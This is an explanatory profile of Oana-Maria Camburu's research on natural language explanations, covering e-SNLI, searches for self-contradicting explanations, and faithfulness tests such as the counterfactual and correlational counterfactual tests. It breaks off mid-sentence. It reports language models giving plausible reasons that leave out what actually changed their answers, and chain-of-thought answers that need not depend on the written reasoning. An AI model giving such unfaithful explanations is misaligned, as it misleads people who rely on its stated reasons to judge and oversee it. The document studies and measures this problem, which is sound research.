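# Oana-Maria Camburu on natural language explanations and whether they are faithful

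## Camburu's case for explanations in words, and the e-SNLI dataset

A natural language explanation gives a reason for an artificial intelligence (AI) model's prediction in ordinary sentences, written by a person or by the model itself. Oana-Maria Camburu, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has spent most of her career on these explanations. She trains models to produce them, then checks whether the reasons are sound and whether they accurately describe what the model did. She checks because a neural network, the type of system behind most current AI, reaches its output through a long chain of numerical operations that nobody can read as an argument. A fluent explanation may have little to do with those operations.

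Camburu holds a master's degree in machine learning and an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique in Paris, according to WING-NUS's speaker page, *Talk Info*. She completed her doctorate at Oxford, where Phil Blunsom and Thomas Lukasiewicz supervised her thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and she stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher. By May 2022, she held a Leverhulme early-career fellowship at University College London, according to her slides *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations* (2022). She has since become an Assistant Professor at Imperial, according to her biography in King's College London NLP's seminar notice *Thoughts You Can Trust?* (2025). An OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant supported her work on *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a paper she co-wrote (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). The grant programme offered $10 million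 in total for technical research on the alignment and safety of AI systems more capable than people (OpenAI, *Superalignment Fast Grants*).

### Why words

When Camburu wrote her thesis, the most common way to explain a model's prediction was to score the features of the input, meaning the words of a text or the patches of an image. In one of her examples, a model gives "The movie was very good" four stars out of five, and the explanation attributes three of the stars to "good" and one to "very".

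Such numbers are hard to interpret. Camburu shows this with a toy model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7 because of "nice". A popular scoring method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what each word adds across the possible combinations of the other words. "Nice" adds 0.7 alone and 0.1 when "good" is present, so it scores 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 alone and nothing when "nice" is present, so it scores 0.3. Another family of methods looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to produce the prediction, which here is just "nice". Both answers are correct by their own definitions, but a reader who sees only coloured bars can't tell which definition produced them.

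In her thesis, Camburu doubts that people find Shapley values easy to interpret, and suspects that they may just look at which scores are largest and whether each counts for or against the prediction. She argues that sentences are easy to understand for the people who have to judge whether a model is reliable. Sentences can also state background knowledge that isn't in the input. To see why "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park", one has to know that a woman is a person, and highlighting words in the input can't show that. Camburu also hoped that models would learn more from training on explanations as well as answers. Finally, she argues that explanations in words are easier to collect than explanations in a formal notation, because people already know how to write sentences.

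Camburu argues the point about misreading in her thesis without testing it on readers, though she and colleagues later compared the two forms of explanation in a study with clinicians. Feature scores have the advantage that they come from probing the model or calculating on it, whereas a text generator can produce any sentence. This advantage is limited, because the scores can also be wrong. When Camburu tested LIME, a widely used scoring method, on a model that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews, LIME ranked a word irrelevant to the prediction first in 14.79% of cases, by one of the two definitions of relevance above.

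### Correct, faithful, consistent

The abstract of the 2023 University of Edinburgh seminar *Can AI Models Give Us Correct, Faithful, and Consistent Natural Language Explanations* sets out three requirements for good explanations in words. An explanation is correct if it gives the right reasons for the right answer, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its decision. A model's explanations are consistent if they do not contradict one another across different inputs.

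A self-driving car, an example from Camburu's thesis, helps show how correctness, faithfulness and consistency differ. Suppose the car accelerates at an empty intersection, with the explanation that no one is crossing. The explanation is correct, since an empty intersection is a good reason to go. But it is unfaithful if the car's controller responded only to the vehicle ahead pulling away. An explanation can also be faithful when the driving policy is dangerous, as when a car accelerates because of a red light and gives the red light as its reason. Judging consistency takes at least two explanations. If the same system accelerates once because no one is crossing and again because people are crossing, something is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the fault is in the driving or the explanations.

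A plausible explanation is one that sounds convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Camburu's slides for a 2021 tutorial at ICML, a machine learning conference, state that plausibility and faithfulness are not the same. They still allow plausibility some value, for instance when a person uses a single explanation to help make a decision. They make a stronger claim about models that generate their own explanations, where plausibility "may fairly lead to higher trustworthiness", and cite the 2018 paper that introduced e-SNLI as support.

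### Collecting the explanations

That paper, *e-SNLI: Natural Language Inference with Natural Language Explanations*, by Camburu, Tim Rocktäschel, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Phil Blunsom, addressed a shortage of datasets of written explanations, most of which were small or narrow. Camburu and her colleagues built theirs on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 labelled pairs of sentences. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is labelled neutral.

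In one entailment pair from the thesis, the premise is that a man in an orange vest is leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The annotator's reason is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. In a contradiction pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The annotator explained that holding a stick requires using hands. In a neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

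The explanations came from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers saw both sentences and the label, and had to explain why the label held. They were asked to focus on what determined the label, skip whatever the two sentences shared, and write an explanation that made sense on its own. For example, "Anyone can knit, not just women" was preferable to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

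Free text is hard to check, so Camburu and her co-authors built many of the checks into the web form. Workers first highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words and some of their own. The form rejected explanations shorter than three words and copies of the premise or hypothesis. For neutral pairs, it also stopped workers from highlighting words in the premise, because they kept explaining what the premise added to the hypothesis instead of what the hypothesis added to the premise. Afterwards, the researchers searched for empty formulas, such as "just because" followed by the whole premise and "doesn't mean" followed by the whole hypothesis, and had 11% of the explanations redone.

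e-SNLI has one explanation for each of roughly 550,000 training pairs and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Camburu graded a random thousand by hand and reports an error rate of 9.6% overall, with 19.5% for entailment, 7.3% for neutral and 9.4% for contradiction. The overall figure looks a little low, since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI and their rates average 12%. Entailment had the highest error rate partly because a full explanation of it may need several arguments, and workers often stopped after one.

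### Answer first or reason first

The authors then trained recurrent networks on the data in two arrangements, both still in use. Recurrent networks predate today's large language models, so the scores are of historical interest.

In predict-then-explain, the network encodes the two sentences, chooses a label, and passes the encoding and the label to a second component that generates an explanation. Camburu saw a weakness in this design. The generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings, so nothing ensures that the explanation reflects how the label was chosen. Explain-then-predict reverses the order. One network generates an explanation from the two sentences, and another chooses the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and her coauthors built a plain version and one with attention, a mechanism that lets the generator weigh individual words of the two sentences as it writes.

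| | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| Human annotators | – | 22.51 | about 90% |

Label accuracy did not fall when the model gave its explanation after the label, and fell by a little over two points when the explanation came first. The share of correct explanations was nearly twice as high in the best explain-then-predict model as in the predict-then-explain model. Not all of that difference is due to the order, because Camburu picked the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy alone and the others for how well they modelled the explanations. She also graded the explanations herself, using the first 100 test pairs, and counted only pairs with the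 right label, of which there were 80 for predict-then-explain. With so few pairs, each percentage could easily be off by five points.

The BLEU column shows why Camburu graded the explanations by hand. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. To see what a good score would be, Camburu compared the third human explanation for each pair with the other two and got 22.51, since people who agree about why a label holds word it quite differently. The predict-then-explain model scored almost the same as the humans with about a third of its explanations correct, and the two explain-then-predict models scored higher than the humans, so BLEU is of no use for judging correctness.

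The evidence from these models that explanations enrich training is thin. Camburu and her colleagues tried the sentence encoder from the predict-then-explain model on ten other language tasks. It did significantly better than the labels-only encoder on four and significantly worse on one. A control model trained to reproduce its input sentences instead of generating explanations did worse on six, so the gain seems to come from the explanations and not from learning to generate text. On two inference datasets from other sources, label accuracy rose by less than half a point, which is within the noise.

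### The shortcut experiment

The more ambitious claim for e-SNLI concerns trust. Other researchers had already found that SNLI contains shortcuts, because the workers who wrote its hypotheses tended to use certain words with certain labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. A model that is given only the hypothesis, and not the premise, can therefore pick the right label 67% of the time.

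Camburu and her co-authors tested whether a model could also generate correct explanations from the hypothesis alone. They trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis and another, with the same encoder, to generate the explanation from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100. Camburu concludes that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for explaining than for labelling, and takes this as evidence that models which generate correct explanations are more reliable than models which only get the labels right.

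The factor of ten overstates the difference, because random guessing would get a third of the three-way labels right but none of the explanations. A fairer comparison is with Predict-then-explain, which sees both sentences. It labelled 80 of the same 100 pairs correctly and gave correct explanations for 34.68% of those, or about 28 pairs. Taking away the premise therefore cut correct labels from 80 to 66 and correct explanations from about 28 to about 7. This is still a large gap, and it supports Camburu's claim that explaining depends on the premise far more than labelling does.

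A model that gives a correct explanation may still have used the shortcut. The experiment shows that a network cannot produce a correct explanation if it isn't given the premise. A network given both sentences could base its label on the word "sleeping" and still generate a sound explanation from the full text, and nothing in predict-then-explain prevents this.

Siegel and colleagues report what looks like a real case, using an e-SNLI example and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Annotators labelled this entailment, but the model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model switched to entailment, with a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that the man is sweeping the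 ground, which implies he is outdoors. By e-SNLI's standards, that is the right answer with an acceptable reason. But the man was also sweeping the ground in the original premise, and the explanation leaves out "greyish", the word that changed the model's answer. Perhaps the colour suggested that the building was seen from the street, but then the explanation should have said so.

One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a correct explanation can accompany a decision made on other grounds. Camburu's own results also suggest this, since the model with the highest share of correct explanations contradicted itself. The quality of a model's explanations is still some evidence of whether it reasons well, and bad explanations seem to be stronger evidence than good ones. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset with more varied text, the predict-then-explain model chose the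 right label 57% of the time, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those correctly labelled pairs were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic, which exposed a weakness that the label score had hidden.

### Later use

Other researchers soon used the dataset. *NILE* (2020), an early system for inference with explanations, was trained on about 532,000 of its examples, after those whose explanation repeated a whole premise or hypothesis were removed. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explainable inference. It also repeats Camburu's complaint that automatic evaluation is unreliable, so researchers compare a sample of 50 to 100 human explanations with a system's output by hand.

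Camburu's own recent work mainly uses e-SNLI to test faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues used examples from the training set to show 75 language models the task, and inserted words into the test pairs to see what changed the models' answers. They also question the value of having models imitate the human explanations, as earlier faithfulness studies did. If people and language models solve the task in different ways, a model that imitates a person's reasons may reveal little about its own.

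The same paper notes that explain-then-predict later became known as chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In the 2018 design, the network that chose the label received only the explanation, so the label had to depend on it. A language model that writes a chain of thought still has access to the question when it answers, so its answer need not depend on the reasoning it wrote. Even in the 2018 design, though, the network that wrote the explanation may in effect have chosen the label first and conveyed it through the wording. A classifier could recover the label from an e-SNLI explanation alone with 96.83% accuracy, partly because annotators favoured different phrasings for different labels, such as "just because" for neutral pairs.

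## Correct and consistent explanations

In Camburu's first experiments on e-SNLI, the explain-then-predict model with attention had the highest share of correct explanations. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, found a way to make the same model contradict itself. They give the example of a model that answers two questions about one photo, saying that there is an animal because there is a dog, and that there is no husky because there is no dog.

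### Searching for contradictions

Camburu and her co-authors automated the search for contradictions. Their method keeps one part of the input fixed and varies the rest. For e-SNLI, they fixed the premise and varied the hypothesis, in four steps:

1. Train a second model to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that would fit them. This reverse model reproduced the original hypothesis word for word in 32.78% of test cases.
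2. Take an explanation from the original model and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting a "not" or by switching templates. Explanations of contradictions often have the form "One cannot X and Y simultaneously", and explanations of entailments "X implies Y". "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" therefore becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse model, together with the premise, to get a new hypothesis.
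4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

In one case, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the new hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

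The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test pairs. The authors checked 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet on". Applied to all 540 pairs, that rate gives about 443 contradictions, which the authors report as a success rate of 4.51%. The model probably contradicts itself more often, because the search misses any contradiction whose wording differs from the prepared statements. The authors also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none.

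As in the example of the self-driving car, a contradiction proves that the explanations or the decisions are flawed, but not which. Both explanations may be faithful. If the photo does show a dog, the model may have detected it when processing the question about animals and missed it when processing the question about huskies. The model may also have made sound decisions both times and generated a false explanation for one of them.

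Camburu and colleagues do not try to determine which of these happened in their examples. The snowboarding pair allows a partial answer. The man is outside, so the model was wrong to label the pair a "contradiction", whether or not its explanation was faithful. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that always gave the same stock reason would never contradict itself.

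### A faster search and a partial remedy

The weak point of this method was its templates, because someone had to write about ten for each label and they suited only e-SNLI. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), Jang, Majumder and colleagues, including Camburu, replaced the templates with ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts and relations between words. Their search adds or removes a negation, swaps an adjective or adverb for its antonym, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human".

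They compared the two searches on WT5-base, a newer explanation model with 220 million parameters. The old search took ten days, tried 24 million contradictory statements and found at least one contradiction for 2.19% of the e-SNLI test pairs. The new one took 40 minutes, tried 88,000 statements and found at least one for 12.88%. The earlier 4.51% counts distinct contradictions rather than test pairs, so it is not directly comparable with these rates.

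Models with higher-rated explanations did not always contradict themselves less, so a quality rating can't replace a consistency test. On Cos-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, people rated WT5's explanations at 0.55 out of 1 and those of an older model, CAGE, at 0.43. Yet the search found contradictions more than twice as often in WT5's explanations (0.95% against 0.42%). On e-SNLI, NILE was rated higher than WT5 and had far fewer contradictions.

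Jang and colleagues also used ConceptNet to reduce the contradictions. For each thing mentioned in the fixed part of the input, they looked up one relevant fact and added it to the input as a sentence. WT5 had explained one pair with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and a close variant with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". When the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model gave the first explanation for both.

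The authors report that this protected 58% of the examples on which the search had succeeded. The overall improvement was smaller, partly because about a fifth of the remaining contradictions were new. On e-SNLI, NILE's rate fell from 3.13% to 2.42%, and WT5's fell from 12.88% to 11.45%, though WT5's drop was not statistically significant.

### From captions to photographs

Correct explanations are harder to get when the premise is a picture, first because some of the labels are wrong. The premises in SNLI are photo captions. Other researchers had made a visual version, SNLI-VE, by replacing each caption with its photograph and keeping the label. But a photograph shows more than its caption mentions. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a caption about a man and woman getting married, with the hypothesis that they are inside a church. The caption doesn't say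 whether they are, so the label was neutral. Other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so neutral is wrong for the photograph.

In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), Do, Camburu and colleagues checked 150 pairs labelled neutral and found that 30.6% had the wrong label. They had three crowdworkers relabel each neutral pair in the validation and test sets. About 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. In a fresh sample, the error rate was 12%, and most of the remaining errors involved ambiguous pictures. When three authors labelled 100 pairs independently, all three agreed on only 54.

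The explanations from e-SNLI had the same problem, since people had written them about two sentences. "Cooking in his apartment is cooking" makes sense if the caption says that a man is cooking in his apartment, but it explains a photograph poorly. Do and her co-authors judged 57% of a sample of the old explanations relevant to the picture, against 83.5% of the new ones they collected for neutral pairs. They then trained models on this mixture. Even among cases with the right label, only 20% of the predict-then-explain model's explanations were relevant, and 35% of the explain-then-predict model's.

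Kayser and colleagues then cleaned the training set, which Do and colleagues had left uncorrected. They ran an inference model on the five captions of each photograph and dropped neutral pairs where the captions clearly pointed to another label. On a hand-checked sample, this cut the error rate for neutral labels from 39% to 24%. They also used keywords such as "synonym" and "rephrasing" to find and remove explanations that referred to the wording of the caption. The resulting dataset has over 430,000 examples and is still noisy.

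### How people rated the explanations

The e-ViL benchmark tested four models the same way on three datasets: the cleaned e-SNLI-VE, VQA-X (questions about everyday photographs) and VCR (commonsense questions about film stills). Earlier studies had each used their own rating method, so their results were not comparable.

Raters first solved the task themselves, and the researchers discarded a rating if the rater's answer was wrong. Raters then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as two thirds, "weak no" as one third and "no" as 0. Three people rated each explanation, and each also rated a human-written explanation of the same example without knowing which was which. The researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly, 300 for each model and dataset.

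The best model, Kayser and colleagues' own e-UG, averaged 68.5 out of 100, while the human explanations averaged 79.3. RVT came second with 62.8, although it received only a list of objects from the image. The researchers conclude that its text generator had learned to write convincing explanations without relying much on the picture. The most common flaw was insufficient justification, which raters noted in about a quarter of each model's explanations.

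The study also confirmed Camburu's earlier complaint about automatic scoring. Of ten metrics, the best had a correlation of only 0.293 with human ratings, and several had no significant correlation on VCR. Camburu had hoped that models would learn more if they were trained on explanations as well as answers, but the results were mixed. One model's accuracy on VCR rose from 35.7% to 48.9%, while e-UG gained at most half a percentage point on any dataset.

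### Adding background knowledge

Some explanations fail because the model lacks an ordinary fact, such as that a bicycle race requires bikes. In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021) built RExC, a system that gathers such facts before it generates an explanation. Given a premise about men in a bicycle race and a hypothesis about people riding bikes, RExC selects the most important words, such as "men" and "bicycle race". It passes them to COMET, a language model trained to generate commonsense facts, and keeps the most relevant results. It generates an explanation from these facts and the input, then predicts the label from the explanation and the input. RExC learns which words and facts to select by training on labels and human explanations, so nobody has to mark them in the training data.

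RExC's explanations got higher ratings than those of the best earlier models on all five tasks tested. On e-SNLI, they scored 94.9 out of 100, against 85.3 for WT5 and 98.1 for human explanations. On e-SNLI-VE, they scored 81.8, against 75.6 for e-UG. Earlier models that explained their answers had usually been less accurate than models that only gave answers, but RExC matched or nearly matched the best answer-only models on four tasks and fell about two points short on VCR.

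The ratings are comparable only within a study. Kayser's raters had given e-UG 68.9 and the human explanations 76.2 on the same dataset, whereas Majumder's raters gave the human explanations 90.6.

Selecting the right words was crucial. Without that step, RExC's rating on e-SNLI dropped to 83.4, slightly below WT5's, even though it still had background facts. RExC's explanations also passed two tests that any faithful explanation should pass, but this doesn't prove they are faithful. As with a chain of thought, the label need not depend on the explanation, because the final step also receives the input.

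### Fewer human explanations

A version of RExC trained without human explanations presented the selected facts as its reasons and still scored 88.3 on e-SNLI. This matters because few tasks have anything close to e-SNLI's half a million explanations, and collecting them is expensive.

In *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* (2021), Yordanov, Kocijan, Camburu and colleagues tried to transfer what a model learns from e-SNLI to a new task with many labels but only 50 explanations. On WinoGrande, which tests whom or what a sentence refers to, the transfer raised the human rating from 35.9 to 44.1 out of 100. On ComVE, where the model must identify the statement that defies common sense, the rating rose from 31.4 to 48.5. The best methods trained on the 50 explanations in a separate final stage, so that the far more numerous labels didn't outweigh them.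 Even the good explanations were often trivial. For ComVE, they either repeated the sensible statement or negated the nonsensical one.

*SparseFit* (Solano, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) also trains models with fewer resources. It used 48 examples and updated about 6.8% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with results competitive with updating all of them. Human raters scored SparseFit's explanations higher on average, at 42 out of 100 against 37 for updating every parameter, but under both methods about half of the explanations did not justify the answer.

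One of their side results shows that a model can label accurately without explaining its labels. When the researchers updated only 0.02% of the parameters, accuracy on e-SNLI was 86.6%, higher than with full training, but the model produced almost no explanations. Its original training had included a similar task without explanations, and the researchers suggest that it reverted to giving only the label.

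### Explanations in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023), including Camburu, tested whether adding explanations to those examples helps on adversarial datasets, which contain inputs designed to expose a model's weaknesses. They tested five models on eight such datasets, seven for inference and one for recognising paraphrases, with eight examples in each prompt. The explanations came from people or from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), which wrote them either unaided or after seeing a few human ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over all the test sets, including two ordinary ones.

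| | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, unaided | ChatGPT, shown human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

Human explanations made three of the five models worse. ChatGPT's unaided explanations made four worse, even though three out of four raters preferred ChatGPT's explanations to human ones. The unaided explanations were too long, and asking for shorter ones raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%. Only the explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing human examples helped every model.

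The content of the explanations mattered too. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their examples, GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than with no explanations.

Whether this amounts to robustness depends on the model. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 8.4 points on the adversarial inference sets and 3.6 on ordinary SNLI, so the explanations helped more on the harder inputs. Zephyr gained 6.5 and 7.1 points respectively, which looks more like a general improvement. He and colleagues also warn against assuming, without further testing, that the explanations models generate in this setup are faithful.

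In a later comparison, without Camburu, the benefit looks more dependent on the task. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) tested four somewhat older models on six ordinary benchmarks. It compared explanations written by humans, by the model itself, and by an outside model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. With o3-mini's explanations, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at spotting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% on logical expressions. Part of that gain may come from getting the models to reason, since asking them to think step by step, with no examples, gave 75.2% and 80.6%.

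On e-SNLI, human explanations barely changed average accuracy, from 72.4% to 72.6%, while o3-mini's explanations lowered it to 60.8%. Earlier work by He and colleagues found clear gains on the same kind of task, but its ChatGPT explanations followed human examples, which may account for some of the difference.

The models' own explanations were the least dependable kind. Dhaini and colleagues used two automatic measures to choose the more faithful ones, but gained only about one point on average with each. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, partly because one was set to count only its top quarter as faithful. On the five tasks other than mathematics, the explanations that the other measure ranked least faithful improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over a random choice, and those it ranked most faithful by 1.1. Unless the measure is at fault, an explanation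 can evidently be useful in a prompt without being faithful.

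## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard because it seems to require knowing how the model reached its decision, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Camburu warns in her thesis against judging faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds. A network can reach the right answer through an accidental pattern in its training data, and a faithful explanation would then sound wrong.

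### Explainers tested on a partly known model

Camburu first studied this problem in explainers, methods that score or select the input words behind a prediction. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues tested explainers on a network that rates beers from written reviews in two stages. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone, so the other words should have no influence.

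Unselected words could still influence the rating if the first stage's selection encoded information about them. For example, it might pass on only "very" whenever the review contained "very good", so that "good" affected the rating without being selected. To rule this out, the researchers ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the network selected all of them again. They also required at least one selected word whose removal changed the rating by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Each remaining review therefore contained at least one word that certainly affected the rating and some that certainly did not.

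Like LIME, L2X and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) sometimes ranked an irrelevant word first. On aroma, L2X did so in 12.95% of reviews, almost as often as LIME, and SHAP did so in 4.24%. SHAP ranked at least one irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one in 9% to 17% of reviews, depending on the aspect of the beer. These rates come from an unusual sample, since only 12% to 23% of the reviews passed both filters.

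One beer review shows why human judgement is a poor check. The only relevant word the model had used to rate how the beer felt in the mouth was "gorgeous", but L2X left it out of its top 13 words, which included "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing". A person who assumed the model was sensible could well have accepted L2X's list.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) has a clearer example of two explainers giving different explanations of the toy film-review model, which checks for "very good" before anything else. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the smallest sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" gets about three times the weight of "very" even though the model stopped before checking for "nice".

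"Nice" gets that weight because the model relies on it when "good" is removed from the review, whereas the sufficient set describes only the review as written. Camburu and her co-authors ask researchers to state which kind of explanation a method is meant to find, because otherwise they may mistake a difference in aims for an error.

### Describing a decision, or determining it

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for explanations in words, separating explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the answer comes first, so the explanation can describe the decision but cannot have influenced it. A chain of thought can both describe the decision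 and influence it. Researchers test that influence by cutting the chain short or adding mistakes to see whether the answer changes.

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure these properties separately. A capable model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy question, so its answer may not depend on that reasoning even if the reasoning is accurate. A model may also depend on written reasoning but use the words differently from a human reader, who would then be misled. The tests by Camburu and her co-authors concern explanatory faithfulness.

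### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

If inserting a word into a model's input changes its prediction, we can tell that the word mattered even when the model's workings are hidden. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) built the Counterfactual Test (CT) on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. The test counts an explanation as unfaithful if an inserted word changes the prediction and the new explanation doesn't mention that word.

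In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the suit's colour.

The researchers tested four designs based on T5-base, a small language model. The designs used one or two networks and generated the explanation with or without access to the predicted label. For each test example, they tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as text from a second model trained to change the prediction. The highest rate of unfaithful explanations was 59.04% of examples, for one design on CoS-E. Insertions changed that design's prediction in 67.45% of examples, and the explanation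 left out the inserted text in 87.54% of those. The lowest rate was 31.05%, on e-SNLI.

These percentages measure how often a search succeeds, and a longer search could find more cases. The authors stress that they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An explanation that omits the inserted word may also describe other reasons accurately. The insertion may instead have worked indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. The authors expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion anyway.

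Their second test, input reconstruction, checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same prediction. A model had labelled one pair neutral with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model predicted entailment for the new pair, so its stated reason did not support its original label.

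The method relies on explanations having a regular form. The researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs and had no way to rebuild those in CoS-E. On ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence in each pair with the explanation. Between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations failed, depending on the design.

No design was consistently the most faithful. In 2018, Camburu and her co-authors suggested that a separate network that explains first might be more faithful than one network doing both jobs. On ComVE, the separate network failed input reconstruction less often (22.7% against 36.9%). But when the researchers combined both kinds of insertion, it did slightly worse on the counterfactual test for e-SNLI and ComVE, and clearly worse for CoS-E.

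### From omissions to correlation

A model could get a perfect score on the CT by repeating its whole input as the explanation. That explanation would include every inserted word but wouldn't show which words mattered. The CT also doesn't measure how far the model's probabilities moved. A rise from 49% to 51% can count because it can change the prediction, while the much larger rise from 1% to 49% doesn't count.

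Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). Across many insertions, the CCT measures the correlation between how far the predicted probabilities shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the words mentioned in explanations shift the predictions no more or less, on average, than the words left out.

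They measure the shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. In one example, the premise is that three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. The researchers changed "horses" in the premise to "joyous horses":

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
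| Before | 0.1% | 75.0% | 23.6% |
| After | 0.1% | 4.9% | 94.4% |

The changes are 0, 70.1 and 70.8 percentage points, and half their sum is about 70 points, or 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the inserted word, as it should after such a large shift. In another pair, inserting "corrupt" before "father and son" shifted the probabilities by only 0.07, and the explanation rightly left the word out. But when inserting "badly" shifted another prediction by 0.02, the explanation still included the word, which lowers the correlation.

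The researchers applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, got these scores when it answered first:

| | CT unfaithfulness | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with long human explanations, were its most faithful according to the CT but its least faithful according to the CCT. They mentioned most of the inserted words, but hardly more often when those words had mattered to the model's answer. The authors suggest this is because the explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question. The human examples in the prompt, which the model was imitating, may be partly responsible.

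### Rare changes and long explanations

The CCT requires the model's probabilities, which aren't always available for proprietary models. In their later study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced the phi-CCT, which records only whether the prediction changed. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original CT accounted for 9%.

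Both correlations depend on how many of the insertions are influential, which has more to do with the choice of insertions than with the explanations. Suppose that 10 out of 100 insertions change the prediction and the model mentions 8 of them, along with 9 of the other 90. The phi-CCT is then

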